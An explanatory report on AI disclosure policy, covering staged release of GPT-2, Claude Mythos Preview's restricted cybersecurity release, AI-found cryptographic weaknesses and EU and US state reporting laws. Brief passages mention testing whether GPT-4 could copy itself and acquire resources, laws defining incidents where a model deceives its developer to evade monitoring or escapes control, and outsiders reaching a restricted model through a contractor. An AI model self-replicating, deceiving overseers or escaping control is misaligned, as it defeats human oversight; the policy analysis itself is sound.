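Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to. For these reasons, security researchers commonly warn the software's maker first and publish later.

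Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research would work the same way, because AI can imitate people and the weakness it exploits is often an ordinary social habit. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection is only a partial answer, because an attacker can train a system to evade the detector, and screening telephone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

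Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should set this argument aside and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Publication becomes inevitable if everyone assumes it is and publishes for that reason.

Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. Publishing could therefore weaken security and still be worthwhile. The contrast with software has also weakened since 2020. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that language models were finding so many bugs that the people who check and repair them were struggling to keep up. When patches take longer, publishing a software flaw early favours attackers too.

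### Cryptography in 2026

In 2026, AI models made two discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it. The discoveries led to opposite decisions about publication, and the difference fits Shevlane and Dafoe's framework well.

The first concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a search by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview worked with one of the company's researchers for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover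 a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies of its findings with the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published a full paper with demonstration code. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so attackers gained almost nothing, and NIST learned of the weakness before it could adopt the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was already moving to new algorithms and needed to know which ones to trust. Anthropic recognised that this was an easy case and asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

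In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings, did not name the affected algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

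The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, a step beyond withholding results. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary of the report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA had disputed these reports and denied that it was slowing AI.

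Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement. She supported careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to assess a discovery and respond, but objected to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

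The fear of theft is the best answer to her, because a spy can steal a discovery that a company keeps unpublished but not one that nobody has made. A pause would help less if others would soon make the same discoveries anyway. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries are not rare, although it is unclear from the joint statement whether they found the same ones. Both companies also have some of the world's most capable models, so their success is weaker evidence about what a less advanced laboratory could do.

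The table compares the two cases with an ordinary software flaw.

| | Ordinary software flaw | HAWK | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on it | Often many users | Nobody yet | Users of some of the cryptography that protects the internet |
| Remedy | A patch, often within weeks | Larger keys or a different scheme | Standards that already exist |
| Time to spread the remedy | Short if updates are automatic | None needed | Long; the two companies aim to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027 |
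| Do defenders need the details? | Yes, to write the patch | Yes, to judge the candidate | Mostly not, because the replacement is ready |
| What became public | Usually the details, after a delay | The full attack | A warning |

The December case is unusual because the companies could warn people about the weaknesses without revealing the details. With most software flaws, the person writing the patch has to know where the flaw is. In this case, NIST had already published replacement standards, designed to resist quantum computers, that use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. A bank can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with its present system. Withholding the method therefore kept useful information from attackers and did little harm to defenders.

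Still, partial disclosure caused confusion. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. That day the NSA alone issued a notice describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Rumours spread that Anthropic had broken a major cipher, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Organisations that use several kinds of encryption also find it harder to decide which to replace first when no algorithm is named. The joint statement reduced the uncertainty without revealing a method, which suggests that a single, clearer warning at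 the start would have been better.

### Is safety a pretext?

Critics of corporate secrecy suspect that companies would keep the same secrets even if AI were perfectly safe, and that they cite safety just to make the practice sound respectable. This suspicion has some basis, since OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details about GPT-4, and the Financial Times described DeepMind's embargo as an attempt to stop competitors from benefiting.

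A company's behaviour can reveal which of the two motives is at work only when they conflict. One test is whether the company accepts a loss for the sake of caution. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 meets this test, since an early release could have brought in customers. Silence about research can also hurt a company, because publishing helps it attract investors and talented staff, as Wasil and colleagues point out. DeepMind may have been hurt in this way. Zeki's figures show that its ratio of arrivals to departures among researchers and advanced engineers fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. The tighter publication rules came during that decline, but so did generous offers from rivals and a shift from open-ended research to products. Even a willingness to lose researchers does not prove a concern for safety,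 because a company might accept that loss to protect a valuable secret.

Withholding findings that are embarrassing but not dangerous suggests a commercial motive rather than a safety one. Former DeepMind researchers said that the lab had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That is difficult to explain as a safety measure. They said that the lab had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, because publishing such research might help attackers but might also start a quarrel with a competitor.

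A company that withholds details out of concern for safety should still share them with people who could neither misuse them nor compete with it. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, but the testers could not fine-tune it and did not get the final version. In the cryptography case, both companies promptly told the government.

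How long a company withholds details is also evidence of its motive. A company worried about misuse should publish once the danger has passed, for instance when users have repaired a flaw. OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret even after newer models had overtaken it, which fits a commercial motive better than a fear of misuse. The continued secrecy doesn't rule out a concern about accelerating AI development, because old training methods may still be useful to a developer who is behind.

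Proof that a company had a commercial motive would not refute the argument for withholding. Whether a paper would help someone break into a hospital's computers depends on its contents, not on whether the company profits by keeping it private. People accept similarly mixed motives from a bank that hides the design of its vault to protect both its profits and its customers.

A company's motives matter when outsiders have to take its word that publishing is dangerous. If it gains from silence, it is likely to overestimate the danger, and its error will be largest for model details, where safety and profit both favor secrecy. It should therefore have to give a separate reason for each thing it withholds, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-4. Wasil and colleagues proposed that companies set up review boards, with members from their safety and security teams, to examine risky publications. Those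 members would understand the dangers better than most outsiders, but they would still work for a company that profits from secrecy.

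## The case for disclosing in stages and to chosen parties

A developer can first tell the people who can act on a finding and tell the public later, or it can publish what a model can do while restricting who may use it. Supporters of this middle position between full disclosure and secrecy want the public warning that Christiano argued for, without giving attackers the means to exploit the finding. OpenAI took this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, and Anthropic took it in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a far more dangerous model.

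### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model in four sizes that generated coherent paragraphs of English. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it released the smallest immediately and the rest over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Parameters | Released at the same time |
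|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave two reasons for delaying the release of the larger GPT-2 models. The delay let OpenAI study each size before deciding whether to release the next, and it gave other people time to prepare for more machine-written text.

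Four outside groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University tested whether readers believed its text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the output after the model had been trained further on a specialised subject. Under OpenAI's standard terms, a partner could use the model only for approved research and had to report every four weeks. It also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds alone.

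The Cornell researchers had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article, picked out the most readable results and asked people whether they found them credible. Stories from the 355-million-parameter model scored about 66%, while those from the two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real articles. A follow-up without hand-picking also found that the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. This was a good reason to think the last release would add little risk. The Middlebury results were less comforting, because further training on extremist writing led GPT-2 to produce ideologically consistent text, and an existing detector caught much less of it.

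OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. OpenAI attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of its own announcement. The warning had therefore drawn the attention of some people interested in misuse, though they showed little technical skill and apparently could do little with it. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

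OpenAI would also have seen no misuse if GPT-2 had never been dangerous, so the absence of misuse does not show that the delay worked. The smaller sizes provide more useful evidence, because anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model for three months before the largest one came out, and OpenAI saw no serious attempt to misuse it. But releasing a model by size is informative only if the small versions resemble the large ones. That was roughly true of fluent prose, but it would not have been true of arithmetic in GPT-3, where the smaller versions could hardly add and the largest usually could.

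Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations:

- Developers should build frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of a release, because OpenAI had found this difficult to do beforehand.
- They should set up legal and technical arrangements that let outsiders help analyse risks. OpenAI had negotiated each agreement separately, and the report suggested vetting researchers once for several models.
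- They should create channels for talking to one another before publication. OpenAI had not known whether other laboratories were about to publish similar models, and it could rarely find out how far attempts to replicate GPT-2 had got.

Critics called the delay in releasing GPT-2 hype, or a blow to open science. Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* recalls that many people thought it overcautious. GPT-2 did prove harmless, and a company gains publicity by describing its product as dangerous. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the concern was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what it had built or how easily produced text would affect the systems that people relied on. It is fairer to judge a precaution by what was known at the time, and the drawback of this one was a nine-month delay.

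The complaint about open science is stronger. Researchers could not check OpenAI's claims about a model they could not run, and they worried about the precedent. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report and later moved to Hugging Face, found in 2023 that developers had more often closed or limited access to language models since GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters mostly stayed open, while large companies tended to close their strongest ones. GPT-2's staged release may not have caused this change, because models were also becoming more capable and more valuable.

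### Structured access and the review board

GPT-2's staged release ended with weights that anyone could download, so OpenAI could not have reversed it. Structured access, a term that Liang and colleagues take from the researcher Toby Shevlane, avoids this problem. In its strictest form, the developer's staff run the tests for an outside researcher. This gives the most oversight, but the staff become a bottleneck and the researcher cannot experiment interactively. An online interface removes the bottleneck, and the developer can still limit how much each person uses the model. Some research, such as developing new methods of training the model further, needs the weights. Liang and colleagues point out that a developer can allow even this by hosting the weights on computers it controls.

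A developer that controls the interface to a model still cannot fully control who uses it or how. Solaiman notes that approved users can share their passwords or screens, and that some attacks on a model require only the ability to send it questions.

Somebody also has to decide who gets access. Liang and colleagues thought it a problem for each developer to decide alone, since one careless release could harm everybody, and in 2022 they proposed a review board drawn from universities, industry and civil society. It would work in five steps:

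1. A developer announces which models are available and which research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, stating the goal, the access required and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three members of the board review the proposal, one of them representing the developer. They may question the researcher before the board makes a recommendation.
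4. The developer approves, rejects or defers the proposal.
5. If it approves, it gives the researcher what the proposal asked for.

The developer could ignore the board's recommendation, but others in the field would be able to see that it had. Liang and colleagues feared that a board without developers would achieve little and that a board dominated by them would lose the public's trust. They thought people find it easier to judge one request than to agree on a general policy, so they expected norms to grow out of many decisions about particular researchers and models, much as case law does.

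The design's main weakness is that the developer has the final say. A developer that keeps out a hostile researcher loses only some reputation, and less if the board's proceedings are confidential. No developer seems to have adopted the board. Four years later, Anthropic was still deciding for itself who could use Mythos Preview, and it said only that an independent body might eventually host such work.

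### Reporting in private

The review board deals with access to finished models. Two later proposals cover what developers should report, including information they have before a model exists.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the information by recipient. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds its models, such as the architecture, data, computing power and training methods of current and upcoming projects. Evidence of dangerous abilities, reports of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive these reports only if it contributed its own, which addresses Hassabis's complaint about "freeloaders".

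This is more generous to rivals than the high threshold that Shevlane and colleagues suggested for reporting dangerous abilities. Like Cotra's proposal, it has difficulty with alignment training, which is both a safeguard and part of how a company builds its models. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but do not draw a precise line between the two.

They also expect companies to hesitate, partly because companies fear the same reputational and legal risks as when they warn governments. A duty to report test results may also discourage thorough testing, because a company that tests less has less to report. The proposed remedies include removing the developer's name from reports that go to rivals and experts, although readers may guess it from the tests described. Developers could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually for honest participation. A law could protect companies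 from liability for what they report and punish false reports.

Kolt and colleagues do not specify when a developer should report. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from a promise sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess risks before and during training and to tell the public how they did so, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases, they would give the details to trusted parties such as their home governments.

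Belfield lists eight things a company could share before training begins:

- the expected start and end dates
- the computing power it will use
- a description of the training data
- the expected abilities of the model, and whether they approach any risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computers
- the security measures
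- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

The company already has this information, so reporting it takes little work. A government could also check several of the items against one another. Training time, computing power and the amount of data should together be consistent with the predicted ability, and the government could ask questions if they were not. This would catch a company hiding a very large training run. It would be much less useful for finding an unexpected skill, because the scaling laws behind the check predict general performance better than particular abilities.

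Belfield's division between public and private information is clearest for security. The public would learn whether a company thinks its protection is adequate, and the government would learn what the protection consists of. There is little reason to keep the testers' names from anyone. It is harder to decide whether to publish dates, computing power and expected abilities. Schools, job centres and retraining providers could use the advance notice, but competitors could work out a company's costs and release plans. Belfield says that somebody must weigh the benefits against the risks, but does not settle the question.

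Competition law complicates reporting between developers. Belfield argues that publishing sensitive information or giving it to a government should not raise competition concerns, but that sharing it privately with selected competitors may. The exchange that Kolt and colleagues propose would therefore be safer if a government or another third party ran it.

The table combines the two proposals with the rule that Anthropic applied to the software flaws Mythos Preview found.

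| Information | Recipient | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and computing power of a training run | Home government, perhaps the public | Before training | Agencies and testers can prepare |
| Architecture and training methods | Government only | Before and during training | Officials can judge the risk without helping rivals |
| Security of the weights | Government in full; the public learns only whether it is adequate | Before and during training | The details would help attackers |
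| Dangerous abilities and near misses | Government, independent experts and developers that also report | Not settled | Others can look for the same problem |
| Unrepaired software flaws | The software's maintainer, then the public | Once confirmed; public within 135 days of the report | The maintainer can repair the flaw before attackers learn of it |

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company published the results and a system card but did not put the model on general sale. The model's existence was already public because a draft blog post had accidentally leaked two weeks earlier.

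Anthropic's previous best model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working attacks. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, the new model took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which its predecessors had never done. Engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had one in the morning.

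Carlini and colleagues described a few repaired flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They said little about the others, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For some of these they published a hash, a short string computed from a document about the flaw. Changing a single letter of the document would produce a different string, and nobody can recover the text from the string. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainer. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that the company had held the finding in April. This method lets a developer make a claim before it can safely give the evidence. However, the developer chooses which findings to commit to, so the method cannot show that they are typical.

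Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic also briefed senior US officials before the launch.

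Anthropic restricted the release to give defenders time. Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools did, but they thought attackers could gain at first if developers released the models carelessly. Anthropic stated in the system card that its safety policy had not required the restriction. The decision was therefore voluntary and did not oblige Anthropic to restrict its next model.

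Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's release with that of GPT-2. OpenAI held GPT-2 back out of general caution, whereas Anthropic had working attacks. OpenAI first gave everybody a weaker model, while Anthropic gave the full model to a few organisations. Anthropic's method helps defenders more, because they can use the dangerous ability itself to search their own code for vulnerabilities.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that the project was "a big deal, and really necessary". He thought that in about six months, models with downloadable weights would match the leading ones at finding bugs. Willison (2026), an independent developer, thought the restriction was a reasonable tradeoff for giving trusted teams time to prepare. These judgements carry some weight because neither man was speaking for a partner. The partners' praise is weaker evidence because they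 were getting free use of the model.

Critics mainly complained that Anthropic had released too little information. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie credited the company with trying to act responsibly but said it had shown the public only a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. flyingpenguin's more hostile *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cybersecurity section of the system card contained no count of the flaws, breakdown by severity or false-alarm rate.

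Carlini and colleagues had partly answered Schneier and Lie's question about how many false alarms the model produces. Human experts checked 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Most of the flaws were memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. But Anthropic had sorted the reports before the experts saw them, so the figure does not measure the rate of false alarms before sorting, which Schneier and Lie had asked about. Publishing that rate would not have helped attackers, so Anthropic had no good safety reason to leave it out.

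Schneier and Lie also noted that Aisle, a security company, had reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. If those models can do the same work unaided, the restriction protected less than it seemed to. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because a flaw is easier to find after someone has published its location.

### Choosing recipients who can act

Anthropic itself chose who would first receive Mythos Preview. Schneier and Lie objected that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say. They accepted that starting with the largest software makers made sense, but worried about the rest, such as medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. Mythos Preview is probably weaker on this unfamiliar software when used alone, but an attacker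 who knows the field could make up the difference. Schneier and Lie recommended giving many more researchers and specialists controlled access.

Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project. They include power, water, telecom and healthcare providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Ranking applicants by how many people an attack could affect is sensible if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters, but it puts a small manufacturer of hospital equipment late in the queue.

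Governments can overrule a developer's choice of who gets access. In June the US government issued an export order that shut down newer versions of Mythos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and Dragos, kept their access to the preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored one version to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign agency that relies on private disclosure from an American company can lose it suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how well the agency protects secrets.

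A private warning is also useful only if the recipient can act on it. Kolt and colleagues say a government body must be able to protect the information, understand it, respond to it and act independently. They admit that governments will need time and talent to meet these requirements. The US government met at least some of them with Mythos. In April, Platformer found it unclear whether officials were accepting Anthropic's offer of help with testing. By June, an official had said that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during an authorised exercise (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

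Software maintainers had a different problem with the number of reports. In their first two months, the initial partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic hired contractors to examine its own reports to avoid overwhelming volunteers, but this slowed the process. Fortune (2026) described a wider danger that AI finds and exploits flaws faster than defenders can respond. If Stamos was right about six months, the value of the head start depends much more on how many important flaws the maintainers repaired in that time than on how many were found.

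### Leaks and insiders

Every new recipient makes a leak more likely, as OpenAI warned in 2019. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse. If each of 50 partners independently has a 1% chance of giving an outsider access, the chance that at least one does is 39%. With 200 partners, it is 87%. These percentages are illustrative, and a real calculation would have to include the suppliers of both the partners and the developer.

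Unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that a small group on Discord, a chat service, had guessed the model's web address and gained access through the systems of a contractor where one member worked. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic began an investigation and found no evidence that the group had affected its core systems.

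The incident is evidence both for and against structured access. The group could use the model but did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out, which nobody could have done to users of Stable Diffusion after its weights leaked. But being able to withdraw access helps little until the developer notices who is using the model. Fortune reported on 23 April, more than two weeks after the launch, that the group still had access and had been using the model continuously.

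Staged disclosure also favours the organisations that get early access. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and Google, which builds competing models. They could search their own code, and learn what the new model was like to work with, months before their smaller competitors. OpenAI's 2019 report recommended that private sharing avoid commercial conflicts of interest and not leave poorer researchers far behind. That is hard when the organisations with the most widely used software are also some of the richest companies in the world.

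Anthropic gained the greatest advantage. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Platformer, observed that a private company now held powerful means of attacking almost all well-known software. Platformer added that the model's weights had become much more tempting to steal. Wider access would reduce Anthropic's lead over other defenders but also create more opportunities for theft and misuse.

A deadline can limit how long insiders keep their advantage. Under Anthropic's 135-day rule for software flaws, the maintainer knows about a flaw privately for a period, and then everyone learns the same facts. Access to Mythos Preview had no comparable date, and Anthropic did not plan to make that model generally available. In September it released a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, to the public with certain cybersecurity tasks blocked. In October it set up three tiers of fuller access that security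 professionals can apply for, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

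## What governments require and request

Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview and set its own deadline for publishing software flaws. Some governments now limit such choices. The European Union and California have disclosure laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has no comparable law, but in 2026 it asked companies for early access to their models and forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models.

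### Three disclosure laws

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for the most advanced models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
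| What the public receives | A summary of the training data | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same |
| What the authorities receive | Technical documentation on request, notice of the most advanced models and reports of serious incidents | Summaries of the risks of internal use, and incident reports | The same, plus a statement of who owns the developer |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
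| What a company may withhold from the public | Everything except the data summary | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not yet in force |

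The EU law gives regulators far more information about models than it gives the public. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a company to document how it trained and tested a general-purpose model and what the tests found, and to give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the required contents, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the computing power. OpenAI withheld these details from the public when it released GPT-4. Officials who receive such details under the EU law must keep them confidential.

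Businesses that build products on a model are entitled to enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, though the developer may protect its trade secrets. Article 53 requires a company to publish only one document about the model itself, a summary of its training data. Companies do nearly the opposite voluntarily, publishing test results and saying little about data. The summary also does little to tell the public what models can do, which is Christiano's aim.

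Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. This is a limited version of the advance notice that Belfield proposed. Developers who publish their model's weights and architecture under an open licence are exempt from most of the paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

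Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, and the others must satisfy the Commission another way. Under the safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of its most advanced models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The signatory has to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

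California's law requires more public disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they do then, how they use outside evaluators, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of internal use. A company violates the act if it doesn't follow its framework. It can change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

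The company must also publish a report on each new model by the day it deploys the model. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

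SB 53 covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but not capability results in general. A company need not disclose its model's mathematics or programming scores, architecture, or training data. It can meet the requirement by publishing a system card. The act does not specify any tests, so two companies can both comply with summaries that are not comparable.

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets a third party use the model for something other than developing or evaluating it. A limited release like Mythos Preview's seems to qualify, because Anthropic's partners used the model to search their own code. Internal use does not count as deployment, but large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of its risks, normally every three months.

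Late amendments to SB 53 moved the internal-use assessments from public to confidential disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The bill followed the governor's veto of a stricter one, SB 1047. The California State Assembly described the new approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

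SB 53 handles redactions well. A company that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security permits, and must keep the full version for five years. This is a step towards requiring a separate reason for each thing withheld. However, protecting trade secrets is a permitted reason, so a company can still redact information for purely commercial reasons if it says so.

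### How New York differs

New York copied most of California's act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the RAISE Act into line with California's.

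The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) highlights the shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the regulator's power to make rules. The 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay reporting by prolonging its investigation.

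Under the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts for regulators. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could demand standardised test results without passing another law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update some of the definitions in that state's act.

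Unlike the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers. If employees who assess or manage critical safety risks tell state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, the developer may not punish them for it. A late amendment removed contractors from this protection. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions matter because both laws otherwise depend on companies to report on themselves.

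### Incidents and penalties

Both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires mass casualties or enormous damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke deception.

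A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which caused no deaths or injuries, would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way. A state might also not be told when a thief copies the weights of a dangerous model, although early notice would give it the most time to prepare. The EU Code is better on this point because it treats the theft of weights as a serious incident and requires signatories to report it within five days.

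The penalties differ even more in size. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it applies to, and far less for the leading ones. Developers below the $500 million threshold have some duties under the state laws, but the main penalty clauses do not mention them. A large company might rather pay a $1 million fine than reveal an embarrassing test result, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general would also harm its reputation.

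### The first enforcement

The EU began using its powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining them, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests.

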